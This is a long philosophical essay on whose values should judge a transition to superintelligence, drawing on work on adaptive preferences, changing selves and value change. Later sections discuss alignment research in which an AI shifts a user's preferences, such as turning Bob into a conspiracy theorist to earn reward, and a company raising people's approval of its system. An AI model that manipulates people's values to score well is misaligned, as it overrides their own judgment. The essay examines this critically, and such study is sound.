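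Howard is both stricter and more lenient than Harman. She argues that people's future gladness alone is not even a weak reason to act, because the alternative might have made them just as glad. But she doesn't discount gladness merely because the choice shaped the person who feels it. In an example from John Rawls, a psychiatrist uses shock therapy to change a patient's philosophical beliefs, and Rawls thought it irrelevant that the patient would later approve. Howard agrees that the approval wouldn't justify the treatment if the treatment had simply implanted it. She adds that the patient might instead have developed views that he or she could defend on independent grounds, and that everyone's values have causes. If having a cause were enough to discredit approval, a child's later gratitude for an education wouldn't count either.

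### Glad of either choice

In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), L. A. Paul and Sunstein examine how transformative experiences affect the test Sunstein helped to invent. They trace the test's appeal to the liberal tradition, since it gives authority to the judgments of the people who make the choice. Lawyers and policymakers might defer to those judgments out of respect, or to promote welfare, because people are uniquely placed to know whether a choice has made them better off. For life-changing decisions, however, Paul and Sunstein argue that the test may give no single answer in "happy-either-way" cases, where people would be happy with whichever option they chose.

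Sunstein had already discussed a milder form of the problem in his 2017 paper. Mary prefers whichever health plan her employer automatically enrols her in, whether it is a cheap one with limited cover or an expensive one with better cover. Thomas, who is seriously ill, follows his doctor's advice to have an operation, but would have followed the opposite advice just as readily. Neither had a settled preference beforehand, and each will approve of what happened. In such cases Sunstein thinks there is "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", meaning that someone has to work out which option makes the person's life go better.

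Paul and Sunstein likewise suggest that welfarist criteria may settle happy-either-way cases. They acknowledge serious questions about incommensurability, the possibility that two lives differ so much that no common measure can rank them. That possibility is hard to dismiss when the choice is between a life of work and scarcity and one in which machines do nearly everything. If officials do find a measure, their account of welfare will decide the matter rather than the later public's approval. Sunstein can accept this because he always regarded people's own judgments as good but imperfect evidence of their welfare. It is harder to accept for anyone who thought the later public had the right to decide because it has to live with the result.

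A case from Harman counts against breaking the tie by asking which choice people would be more strongly glad of. That test would favour the transition by 60 points to 20 in the numerical example. In Harman's case, a woman with four children is only just coping, and she knows that a fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the baby, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was sensible. The stronger feeling would favour having the baby, because love produces stronger preferences than prudence does, but Harman thinks she should not have it.

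Sunstein argues that the test still rules out some options. If an employer puts salad at the front of the cafeteria and a worker starts choosing it but dislikes it, the change fails the test. A transition that later people hated would fail too. This is a useful minimum, but the most manipulative transitions would be the most likely to pass. Sunstein himself mentions the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother.

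Howard's solution is to consider how people would feel in every possible future and ask how each attitude would arise. She takes her example from A. J. Liebling, who reported that an old French circus clown had thanked his father on television for breaking his legs when he was a child, so that he would walk comically. The broken legs had closed off most other careers, so the clown's gratitude may have been an adaptive preference. He would presumably also have been glad if his father had left his legs alone, and there wouldn't have been the same reason to doubt that attitude. So the father should have left them alone. Where neither approval is suspect, Howard thinks the comparison can't settle the matter, and the person deciding has to look for other grounds.

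Her method might count against an irreversible transition. A public that can't go back has some reason to accept its situation, while a public that declines the transition can usually change its mind later. Supporters would answer that declining also closes off options, especially for people who die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. They would add that the earlier public's preferences may be adaptive too.

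### Whether anyone could compare the two lives

After a transition it may be hard to find anyone who meets Mill's conditions. People born later know only life with superintelligence, and an earlier public knows only life without it, so both resemble Mill's pig in this one respect. That also casts doubt on the later public's rating of 20 for the old life in the example, since most of the people who give it will never have lived that life.

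Older people will have lived both ways, but the transition may have changed them. Mill considered a similar objection, that many people who love poetry or learning in their youth later sink into idleness, apparently preferring it. He replied that they had usually lost the capacity for the higher pleasure, often through lack of use, and he accepted as judges only people who could still appreciate both kinds of pleasure. The vampires in Paul's talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014) have all been human, but a vampire may no longer be able to enjoy what she used to love about being human. People who held out against superintelligence and kept their old values might have the opposite problem, if they never learned to appreciate what everyone else enjoyed.

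A defender can object that this sets the standard too high, because acquiring any new taste changes a person a little. A woman who learns to love opera has changed, and her friends still take her word that it was worth the effort. But she can also play the pop songs she used to like, so she doesn't have to rely on her memory of them. After an irreversible transition, people could make this kind of check only if some communities still lived without superintelligence and people could move in and out. Those who moved would change too. Pettigrew cites evidence that emigrants' values tend to shift towards those of their new country. But people moving in opposite directions would be under opposite influences, so if most of them came to prefer the same way of life, their agreement would be better evidence than the contentment of people who had never left.

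## The view that both publics' values should be weighed

The earlier public makes the decision and the later public lives with the result, so it seems unfair to consider the values of only one of them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) works out how an individual whose values may change could weigh both her earlier and later values. He suggests that she should think of herself as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, in which her present self is in charge for now but decides on behalf of them all.

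Behavioural economists also model a person as several selves who want different things. In *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) ask which of these selves has authority. On Pettigrew's account, no single self does, because the decision is for the whole person.

### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Police work would give her very little control over what she does, so she now rates that career at 3 and conservation at 5. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joins the police, she will come to care more about conformity and will then rate police work at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same and she will still rate it at 5.

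If Aneri ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of a and her future self a weight of 1 − a, police work scores 3a + 10(1 − a) and conservation scores 5 for any a. She should join the police if a is less than 5/7, or about 0.71, even though she now prefers conservation.

The general rule has two steps:

U(h) = α₁u₁(h) + α₂u₂(h) + … + αₙuₙ(h)

V(option) = P(h₁)U(h₁) + P(h₂)U(h₂) + …

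Here h is a complete history of the world, including the time before the choice, and u₁(h) is how highly the first of her selves values that history. The weights α lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The second line is the ordinary expected-value formula, where P(h) is the probability she now assigns to h if she takes the option. She picks the option with the highest V.

The formula uses only her present self's probabilities. Pettigrew's reason is that all her selves want their beliefs to be true, so none of them can object if she relies on the best evidence she has now, including evidence about what they would think. Her selves have no such common aim for their desires, so they can object if she uses only her present ones.

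Pettigrew also argues for taking a weighted average rather than combining the ratings in some other way. In the numerical example, the earlier public rates life without the transition at 60 and life with it at 40, and the later public rates them at 20 and 80. A compromise of 30 and 50 would depart from both publics' ratings more than it needs to, because 40 and 60 would be closer to both. He shows that every compromise has this defect unless it is a weighted average, provided that distance is measured in the usual straight-line way. The argument doesn't help with choosing the weights, since no weighted average has the defect.

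### Which ratings go into the sum

In one version of the calculation, both publics rate both lives, with weight w on the earlier public's ratings and 1 − w on the later public's. Life without the transition then scores 60w + 20(1 − w), and life with it scores 40w + 80(1 − w). Life with the transition scores higher whenever w is below 0.75.

Pettigrew's rule leaves out one of those four ratings, because it counts only the ratings of selves who exist in the history being rated. A police officer with Aneri's new values would rate conservation at only 1, but Aneri never becomes that officer if she goes into conservation. A public that declines the transition keeps its values, so by the same rule life without the transition scores 60 whatever the value of w. Life with the transition still scores 80 − 40w, because the earlier public exists in that history too, before the change. The transition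 now scores higher only if w is below 0.5.

| Earlier public's weight | Both publics rate both lives: without / with | Only those who exist in a history rate it: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30 / 70 | 60 / 70 |
| 0.5 | 40 / 60 | 60 / 60 |
| 0.6 | 44 / 56 | 60 / 56 |
| 0.75 | 50 / 50 | 60 / 50 |

At a weight of 0.6 the two methods disagree, and Pettigrew's seems better. The 20 is how the later public rates a world without the transition, but nobody in that world has the later public's values, so nobody there rates their life at 20. Counting the 20 would lower the score of life without the transition on behalf of people who never exist.

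Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, had reached a similar conclusion from a case about marriage. A woman knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Bykvist argues that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to what she ought to do. *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'* (2007) endorses his solution in its broadest form.

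The weighted sum also gives an answer where later approval can't. The unhappy-either-way case swaps each public's two ratings. Declining then scores 40 and going ahead scores 20 + 40w, so going ahead scores higher only if w, the earlier public's weight, is more than half.

### Whether the two publics share a scale

All these figures assume that a point means the same to both publics. Suppose the later public's ratings were 10 and 40 instead of 20 and 80. It would still prefer life with the transition, and would rank any gambles between the two lives in the same order. If both publics rate both lives, the transition now wins when w is below 0.6. On Pettigrew's rule, the transition scores 40w + 40(1 − w), which is 40 at every weight, so it always loses to life without the transition, which scores 60. The change of scale has reversed the verdict without changing either public's preferences.

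Moving the zero point can have the same effect. Subtracting 20 from both of the later public's original ratings makes them 0 and 60. When both publics rate both lives, this makes no difference, because both lives lose the same amount and the transition still wins when w is below 0.75. On Pettigrew's rule, only life with the transition loses anything. It scores 60 − 20w, which is never more than 60. Pettigrew points out that the same problem affects decisions for groups of people if the options may change who those people are or what they value, and a transition may change both.

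He believes that how strongly a person wants an outcome is something real that can be measured. For a single self, we can measure it by offering her gambles. Suppose her worst outcome counts as 0 and her best as 100. If she is indifferent between a quiet life and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, then the quiet life is worth 60 to her. But this method gives each self her own scale, and we can only add their values together on a shared one.

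Pettigrew rejects several familiar ways of getting a shared scale. The economist John Harsanyi suggested that one person imagine being each of the others and rank their situations. Pettigrew doubts that someone without children can imagine being a parent well enough to do that. Another proposal sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. On that scale, a woman who keeps imagining more wonderful lives would value her actual life less each time, even though it had not got worse. If superintelligence gave people a clearer idea of how good life could be, this method would also give their lives lower scores.

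A more promising idea, which comes from the philosopher Jacob Ross's work on comparing moral theories, is to find two outcomes whose value hasn't changed and use them as fixed points. Aneri might say that joining the police hasn't affected how much she likes chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Pettigrew answers that each outcome includes whether she eats the ice cream as a police officer or as a conservation officer, and her view of both careers has changed. She can say only that the gap in value between chocolate and vanilla is the same as before, which fixes the size of a point on her scale but not where zero is.

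In Pettigrew's own solution, Aneri compares the change in her rating of an outcome with a difference between her old ratings. She may be able to judge, for example, that police work has risen in her estimation by as much as she used to prefer chocolate to vanilla. This fixes her new rating for one outcome in terms of her old ratings, and a second such judgment fixes both the zero and the size of a point on her new scale. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to ask people to judge when two differences are equal, which doesn't require them to sense the absolute strength of any desire.

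Pettigrew's answer works best for one person with a good memory and is harder to apply to the two publics. A woman who lived through the transition might remember rating the old life 60 and the new one 40. If she now judges that the new life has risen in her estimation by twice that 20-point gap and the old one has fallen by the same amount, her ratings on her original scale are 80 for the new life and 20 for the old. But she can make these judgments only after the transition, and the earlier public needs them before it, so it has to predict them. People born later have no old ratings to start from, so after a few generations nobody could place the later public's ratings on the earlier public's scale in this way.

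### How much detail to include

The verdict can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. He rates not adopting at 1 and adopting at 2, and he would still rate adopting at 2 overall at every later time. But as he gets to know her, he will change his mind about whether she is an introvert or an extrovert. At each time, he will give a rating of 6 to whichever seems more likely and −10 to the other.

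If the outcomes specify only whether he becomes Sophie's father, adopting scores 2 and wins. If they also specify what Sophie is like, then in some histories he spends years hoping for an extrovert when she is an introvert, and the sum includes the −10 he gave to her being an introvert. With equal weights for all his selves, adopting then scores 0 and loses, even though only the description of the outcomes has changed.

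Pettigrew replies that the description has to include everything that any of his past, present or possible future selves would care about, so that any further detail would make no difference. This works in principle, but the public before a transition would have to list what people will care about afterwards, which may include things nobody has thought of yet.

### Why asking people twice is not enough

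In Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent, a case based on Bykvist's work, a man's choice to adopt would pass an "as judged by themselves" test applied both before and after the adoption. He prefers parenthood each time, by 128 to 120 before and by 12 to 8 after. Because the test records only which option he ranks higher, it doesn't show that his life has become worth much less to him.

A transition could do the same to a whole public. People might look forward to it slightly more than they enjoy their present lives, then find that it has made nearly everything seem less worthwhile to them, the old way of life even more so than the new one. They would have consented to the transition beforehand and would still approve of it afterward.

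In his 2022 paper on nudges, Pettigrew keeps the idea of asking at both times but changes the question to whether the weighted sum favours the nudge, both before it happens and afterwards. If the man gives his present self three quarters of the weight, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Staying childless scores 120, because his values would not change, so the nudge fails. Adopting would score higher only if he gave his present self more than about 93 per cent of the weight.

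With the same weights, adopting scores 38 against 12 for the contented man who would come to adore his child, so the nudge passes. This is surprising because Pettigrew's complaint about Thaler and Sunstein's original test was that this nudge passed it. Pettigrew can reply that their test relied entirely on a preference the nudge had created, while the replacement relies partly on how much the man already cares about his future self. If the man cared very little, and kept more than about 97 per cent of the weight for his present self, the nudge would fail.

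A critic of weighing could question the comparison that makes Unhappy Parent look so bad. If the father's ratings after adopting were 120 and 80 rather than 12 and 8, his preferences would be the same, but adopting would win with a score of 126. The case therefore shows that asking twice is inadequate only if his life really has become worth less to him, and not if he has just started using smaller numbers. Most people would probably accept that a person's life can become worth less to them, for instance in a severe depression, but this is harder to establish for a public.

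In the numerical example, an earlier public that gives its own values three quarters of the weight scores the transition at 50 and declining at 60, so it refuses. A later public that gives its own values three quarters of the weight scores the transition at 70 and approves. The transition fails the test because the weighted sum has to favour it at both times. The earlier public can still veto the transition, but it is supposed to consider the later public's values first.

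### Who sets the weights

In the 2022 paper, Pettigrew argues that the present self normally has to give every other self at least some weight, because it decides for the whole person. It may owe more weight to a future self who will feel most of the effects, or to a past self whose sacrifices it now benefits from. Otherwise, it can favour selves it identifies with or weight them all equally. It can also ignore a self whose values it finds morally abhorrent. For example, someone who has come to find eating meat abhorrent need not consider what his meat-eating past self wanted.

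Most of this carries over to publics. People born after the transition will feel most of its effects, which is a reason to give their values a lot of weight, but people who gave things up to make it possible have a claim too. The exception for abhorrent values is more troublesome, because it may let each public ignore the other in the cases where they disagree most. An earlier public that finds the later one's values abhorrent can set w at 1 and refuse the transition, while a later public that finds the earlier one barbaric can set w at 0 and approve it.

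Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance because it barely restricts the weights. She says that rationality, as the theory presents it, requires only that they add up to one. She discusses Pettigrew's character Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to commit him irrevocably to giving a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He would like to accept, but knows that once retired he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Whether the weighted sum favours accepting depends on the weights.

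Pettigrew adds that people may reasonably favour selves who resemble them, which supports accepting in Fernando's case. Burri answers with the example of Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should tie up the money for portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give Fernanda's later values more weight because they are morally better. The theory can accommodate that too, and Burri objects that it can accommodate so much. She finds it more useful for checking a decision than for reaching one, but she recommends the book because she doubts any decision theory can do much better.

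Pettigrew largely accepts the point. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a blog post about the book, he writes that duties to other selves leave "a lot of wiggle room". The duty to give everyone some weight rules out weights of 0 and 1, but in the numerical example the verdict changes at 0.5, so his theory permits either choice.

One person can accept that freedom because she will be the one who benefits or suffers. Members of a public will disagree about w and need some way to settle it. The obvious way is a vote, but only the earlier public can vote before the transition. It could refuse the transition by voting itself a weight above 0.5, which would give it almost the same power as it has under the view that only the earlier public can consent. The main difference is that it would owe later people an explanation of why they count for less.

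### When the later public is larger

Pettigrew borrowed his method from theories of how groups should decide, and in the blog post he mentions that whole societies also face the problem of changing values when they try to shape the far future. But applying the method to a society again raises a difficulty, because the people who suffer through a change may not be the ones who benefit. If Aneri joins the police, she is frustrated for a while and then enjoys the benefit herself, whereas people who hate a society's transition and die before it improves anyone's life get nothing in return. John Rawls made this objection to utilitarianism, saying that it treats a whole society as though it were one person, for whom one part of life can make up for another.

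The usual way to treat separate people fairly is to count each equally. If nine people live after the transition for every one who decides beforehand, w is 0.1, and the transition scores higher, 76 to 60. More generations would bring w closer to 0, so the objections of everyone alive today would have almost no effect on the result.

One can resist this by giving less weight to later people, just as Pettigrew allows a person to give less weight to their more distant selves. If each generation counts for half as much as the one before it, the earlier public has just over half the total weight however many generations follow, so the weighing comes out narrowly against the transition. But this discount is harder to justify to other people than to oneself, since someone born in 2200 could fairly ask why her happiness should count for so little.

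When a choice also affects how many people will live, even the rule that weights add up to one becomes doubtful. Pettigrew says in a footnote to the 2022 paper that the rule may be implausible where histories contain different numbers of selves, for the same reason that average utilitarianism is. Suppose that if the public declines the transition, ten generations of equal size, including the present one, will live, and all of them will rate their lives at 60. If the public accepts it, only one more generation will live, and it will rate its life at 100. If everyone counts equally, the average with the transition is 70, so the transition comes out better even though it leads to human extinction.

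Adding up the ratings instead would avoid that result, since the total is 140 with the transition and 600 without it. But a transition that doubled the size of the nine later generations, and left them rating their lives at 50, would have the higher total, 940 to 600, even though everyone would rate their lives lower than people would if the public declined.

With nine later people for every earlier one, the transition wins as long as the later public rates its life above about 62. Suppose the later public would rate life with superintelligence at 55, but the company that built the system influences what people want and so raises the rating to 65. The transition's score rises from 53.5 to 62.5, which is above 60, so the transition now wins. The company has improved nothing that people cared about beforehand. Pettigrew would object to a government that used its power in this way, but his objection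 doesn't come from the weighted sum, because the sum treats ratings of 55 and 65 in the same way.

The weights could reflect the difference, because Pettigrew's formula lets them vary from one history to another. A public might give full weight to later values in histories where people came to them freely, and very little where a company had implanted them. It might also give more weight to changes that people wanted in advance. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, is serious about everything and wants to be a little more frivolous, so he considers spending more time with a friend who has the right balance. He would have little reason to complain if his friend changed him, but a man who wanted to stay serious might have good reason to. Pettigrew spends three pages on higher-order utilities, which measure how much people value having particular values, and Strohmaier's review (2021), also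 titled *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that readers may want more.

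## The view that the way values change decides the matter

A public that wants to give implanted values less weight has to know which values were implanted. On the fourth view, the authority of the later public's approval of the transition depends entirely on how that public acquired its new values. Its approval has full authority if it acquired them in the right way, and little or none otherwise, however sincere the approval is.

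Suppose two women give up meat. One does so after a year of reading about farms and arguing with her friends, and the other does so because her sister hypnotises her. People can agree that the first woman's conviction deserves more respect, whether or not they admire vegetarians. They are judging how each woman changed her mind, so they don't have to settle who is right about meat.

When people would be happy with either choice once it was made, their approval alone can't settle which is better, but how they came to approve might. The view also gives sensible results in earlier cases. The drugged woman's gladness doesn't count, but the Swiss men's approval of women's suffrage does, because they came round to it after twelve years of argument. The same test applies to the public's values before the change, so a refusal based on propaganda against AI would have no more authority than approval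 based on propaganda for it.

### Sour grapes and character planning

Much of the debate about the right way for values to change starts from Elster's distinction between two ways of coming to want only what one can get. In the fable of the sour grapes, the fox doesn't decide to stop wanting the grapes. Elster stressed that the change happens without the fox noticing, so he sincerely believes that they are sour. A Stoic who knows that he can't have everything he wants may instead set out to want less. He has a reason for doing so, chooses the exercises, and can explain what he is doing. Elster called this character planning, though the Stoic might give the same answers as the fox in a survey.

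Elster thought that sour grapes usually lowers people's opinion of what they can't have, while character planning usually raises their opinion of what they can have. A man in an imperfect marriage, for example, may dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he may learn to appreciate the woman who accepted him.

Both kinds of change appear in the numerical example. The later public rates life without the transition at 20, down from the earlier public's 60, which looks like sour grapes. It rates life with the transition at 80, up from 40, which looks more like an acquired taste. If a critic proves that the first change was sour grapes and restores the 60, the later public still prefers the transition, by 80 to 60. If the critic discredits only the second change, the later public still prefers the transition, by 40 to 20. Either change alone reverses the earlier ranking, so the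 critic has to discredit both to restore it.

These traces are only clues, because people may also think less of the old life after learning something about it. Elster separated learning from adaptation by considering what happens when the options shrink again. Suppose a villager says she prefers the village, but moves to the city when a road is built and comes to prefer it there. If the road closes and she soon says she prefers the village again, her preferences were following her options, but if she still misses the city, she learned something there. Nobody could run this test on a whole public after an irreversible transition.

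Elster also argued that if people are free to do otherwise, necessity can't be what makes them want what they have. So if a later public could go back but chose not to, its choice would be much better evidence than the approval of a public that could not go back. It might still have been swayed by propaganda, which Elster treated as a separate problem.

### Rival tests

The philosopher John Christman let the person herself judge whether a desire is her own. In his 1991 account, it is her own if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her reflection has to be reasonably rational and free of self-deception and anything else that stops her from thinking properly. In later work, his test was whether she could learn how the desire developed without feeling alienated from it. The hypnotised vegetarian might be horrified to find out what her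 sister did, or she might think her sister did her a favour. In the second case, her new conviction passes this test, unless the hypnosis also caused that reaction.

Serene Khader, who writes about development and women's empowerment, doubts that a lack of autonomy is the problem. A woman in a poor household may give the best food to her husband and sons, go hungry herself, and say that this is how things should be. She may have thought hard about it and struck the best bargain open to her. For Khader, her preference is still inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and is one she would probably give up once she could examine it and live in better conditions. Applying this test requires an account of flourishing, but not a reconstruction of the woman's thinking. Khader wants people from different cultures to work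 out a minimal account together.

Rosa Terlazzo's *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016) tries to avoid telling the woman that she has chosen badly. It applies the requirement to the options a person has, not to the one she ends up preferring. If the woman could have eaten properly without losing her home, her sacrifice is her own business. By the same reasoning, people who praise life with superintelligence deserve more trust if they have a decent alternative than if they have none.

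According to *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021), philosophers have reached no consensus about what makes such preferences a problem. The paper discusses Dale Dorsey's argument that something other than adaptation always explains what is wrong. On this view, the hungry woman's situation is bad because she is hungry, regardless of how she came to accept it. If Dorsey is right, the history of a public's values can at most be a clue to whether something else has gone wrong.

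Agnes Callard has described a kind of change that these tests don't quite capture. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, a podcast conversation with Robin Hanson, she notes that she can believe square dancing is valuable, and be glad it exists, without having any interest in it herself. Valuing it would also involve being disposed to want to go. Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work to value what they so far only believe is valuable. A student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects she is missing something. She may have to bribe herself with chocolate to sit through a symphony, and she knows chocolate is a poor reason for listening to one. She also has a better reason, but she can't yet fully state it. The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, quotes Callard's phrase for this kind of reason, an "inchoate, anticipatory,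 and indirect grasp of some good".

In Paul's vampire story, a bite changes the person all at once. Callard's student changes herself over months, and can give up if she finds nothing to value in music. Aspiration is therefore a good model of how a person could reason her way into values she doesn't yet hold, but it fits a public less well. Some people may aspire to live with superintelligence, but their neighbours who are forced to go along are not aspiring to anything. The student also has a teacher who already loves music, whereas nobody can yet show the public what a good life with superintelligence looks like.

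### Bad for her then, good for her now

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from an earlier standpoint and good for her from a later one. Suppose a girl grows up where women may not study, and by sixty she has built her life around her household and loves it. Replacing that life with a place at a university might well harm her. Yet at fifteen she would have been better off at school, and would have come to love different things. Terlazzo holds that both claims are true on the most widely defended accounts of well-being, so switching from an account based on desires to one based on objective goods, for example, would not by itself avoid the conclusion.

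She separates the question of whether people were right to bring about a transition from the question of how to treat the people who now exist, since the two are easy to confuse. Even if the transition produced these people's values in an objectionable way, they may be better off getting what they now want, and reversing the transition to undo the wrong could harm them badly.

Terlazzo's earlier standpoint also involves comparing the girl's life with another that would have changed her just as much, not with one in which she stayed as she was at fifteen. Most of the examples so far compare change with no change. A public deciding about superintelligence may likewise have more than two options. It could approve of some transition and still have good reason to refuse the one proposed.

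### New problems, new values

Technology can change values without anyone intending it to. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, build on the American philosopher John Dewey and treat values as tools that people carry over from earlier experience and try out in new situations. A new technology may put people in what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which something feels wrong but nobody can yet say what. People then investigate and try out solutions, and in doing so they may revise a value or form a new one.

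In 2013, Google introduced Google Glass, glasses with a camera. The company understood privacy as control over one's own data, and promised this to wearers. That didn't protect other people, such as someone in a gym locker room who couldn't tell whether the man opposite was filming. People began to talk about other sides of privacy, including the courtesy of ignoring strangers. In another of the paper's cases, employers could find an old photograph or conviction online in seconds, and in 2014 Europe recognised a "right to be forgotten". Sustainability is the paper's example of a largely new value, which emerged because older values such as efficiency and safety were inadequate for dealing with global environmental damage.

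None of this looks like manipulation. In the Glass case, the company had its own definition of privacy, and the public came to define it in other ways. If superintelligence changed values only in this way, the later public's approval would deserve great respect.

However, unease can also go away because people get used to what caused it. A public that stopped minding cameras would feel just as settled as one that had found a better idea of privacy. Van de Poel and Kudina can reply that whether a solution works depends largely on the outside world, not on what people think of the solution. But they also say that the values by which people judge success may change during the inquiry. Google Glass also took no part in people's discussion of it, whereas people unsettled by superintelligence would probably ask it to help them work out what was wrong.

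### What AI designers owe to changing values

Ammann has turned these concerns into a problem for AI designers. She argues first that human values are malleable. People are born without a complete picture of the world, so they keep meeting situations that they have no attitude to, and can only acquire one by changing. She doesn't count every change of mind as a change in values. If I lose interest in a yellow box on learning that it no longer contains chocolates, I still value chocolate as much as before. Much approval of superintelligence might also involve no change in values, for instance if people came to want it only because it cured diseases they already wanted to cure.

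In the rest of her series, she adds that some ways of changing values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems can increasingly affect how values change. Designers therefore have a duty to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. For example, an assistant that held its user to everything he believed at twenty would prevent legitimate changes.

Ammann illustrates legitimacy with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley watches videos that a recommendation algorithm supplies and is obsessed with jazz within weeks. Ammann asks how far each of them determined the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. By this test, Daniel's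 change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't, while Finley's has features of both. She presents the test as a starting point and accepts that it would forbid some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful.

The second half of her criterion may be too strict. Parents can't stop halfway through becoming parents, and few people think that this taints their love for their children. It seems enough that they chose freely to become parents. But many people would not enter a transition freely, so the power to stop or redirect it matters much more.

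### Reward functions that an AI can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled a similar problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The standard model for training an AI to act has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. They added a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. They called the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process.

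In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. As he is, Bob wants never to see them, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If the AI turned him into one, he would want to see them always. No single policy is best by both of Bob's reward functions, and the paper calls such a situation normatively ambiguous. Two obvious ways of scoring the AI's behaviour are:

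real-time score = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

initial score = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₀(step 1) + R_θ₀(step 2) + …

The real-time score judges each step by the preferences that Bob has at that step. Showing him conspiracies loses 100 points the first time and earns 100 every time after that, so the AI ends up 100 points ahead after three steps if it converts him. Carroll and colleagues argued that recommender systems trained on clicks implicitly optimise something like this. The initial score judges every step by the preferences that Bob started with, which protects him from conversion. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under this score is to keep him one, which Carroll and colleagues called reward lock-in.

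Their main result came from comparing eight notions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, all of which had flaws. Some led the AI to influence people in undesirable ways, while others were so risk-averse that in many settings the AI could only do nothing. One of the risk-averse notions permits an action only if it is at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person might have. Under that rule, the earlier public's preference is enough to rule out the transition in the numerical example. The rule would also exclude any other change that made even one possible public worse off by its own standards.

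They also find, more importantly for the fourth view, that if someone retells Bob's story without changing any of the numbers, the influence may seem desirable. For example, reading lessons could replace the conspiracies. A boy hates the lessons, but once he can read, he would hate to have missed them. Most people would want the AI to teach the boy and leave Bob alone. The rewards therefore don't contain the information that separates education from indoctrination, so somebody has to supply it.

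### Attempts to supply it

Papers from 2025 and 2026 try to distinguish kinds of value change in different ways. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgments shift while an AI is learning from them. If a shift reflects better-formed preferences, the paper suggests giving the later answers more weight. If it is random fluctuation, the training method should be robust to it. The engineer therefore has to find out why the judgments shifted before choosing a method.

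*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limits on how an AI may change a person. The AI shouldn't set the person's impulses, goals, identity and values against one another, and the person should endorse the whole course of events by the preferences they have at the end. The second constraint in effect lets the later self judge, and a converted Bob would endorse his conversion. Two further constraints could rule out his conversion. The AI must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape his preferences, and it should keep his options open where it is unsure what he really wants.

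The remaining constraint limits influence directly. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences someone would have at time t with the AI and those she would have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Then:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their definition limits how far the person may ever be from the baseline. Their limit on the total difference also has an odd consequence. A lasting difference of 2 points uses up a budget of 100 in fifty steps, so an AI tutor that gave a girl a lifelong love of opera would eventually exceed any fixed budget. A different baseline could fix that, and for education they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. For a transition, however, the dispute is mostly about which baseline to choose. They acknowledge that their constraints are normative choices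 and "not uniquely correct".

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worry more about values that can't change. In their model, each person's values drift at random and move towards those of her neighbours, towards whatever would best fit current conditions, and towards her AI assistant's picture of her. That picture lags because the assistant updates it gradually from her past values. If the best fit moves from 0, where her values are, to 1, and she closes a fifth of the gap at each step, she reaches 0.36 after two steps without an assistant. If an assistant still places her at 0 and each step also pulls her back by three fifths of her distance from 0 at the start of that step, she reaches only 0.24. They call this danger value lock-in, and conclude that an assistant's alignment should adapt over time.

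Tomašev and colleagues' measure of success would trouble Elster. In their model, people do better the more closely their values fit their surroundings, so a fox that stops wanting the grapes it can't reach does very well. They say they make no ethical claims, and that resisting a social process may sometimes be a moral necessity. The model can show when AI slows adaptation, but not whether people ought to adapt.

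### Standards that the transition also changes

All these tests express values. People who prize reflection and independence will choose tests that reward them, but a transition might produce people who prize them much less. Those people might think a year of reading about farms a waste of time, and a painless adjustment by a trusted machine a more sensible way to acquire a conviction. The transition would then pass by their standard but fail by the earlier public's. The tests therefore can't settle whose values count without first settling whose standard of legitimacy counts, which raises the same dispute again.

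One reply is to judge how values changed by the earlier public's standard. This isn't quite the same as letting that public decide, because people can dislike a change and still accept how it came about, as atheist parents may when their daughter becomes a nun after long thought. But a standard doesn't deserve authority just because it came first. Many people in 1900 thought a wife should take her political opinions from her husband, and by that standard much of what changed women's minds over the next century was improper.

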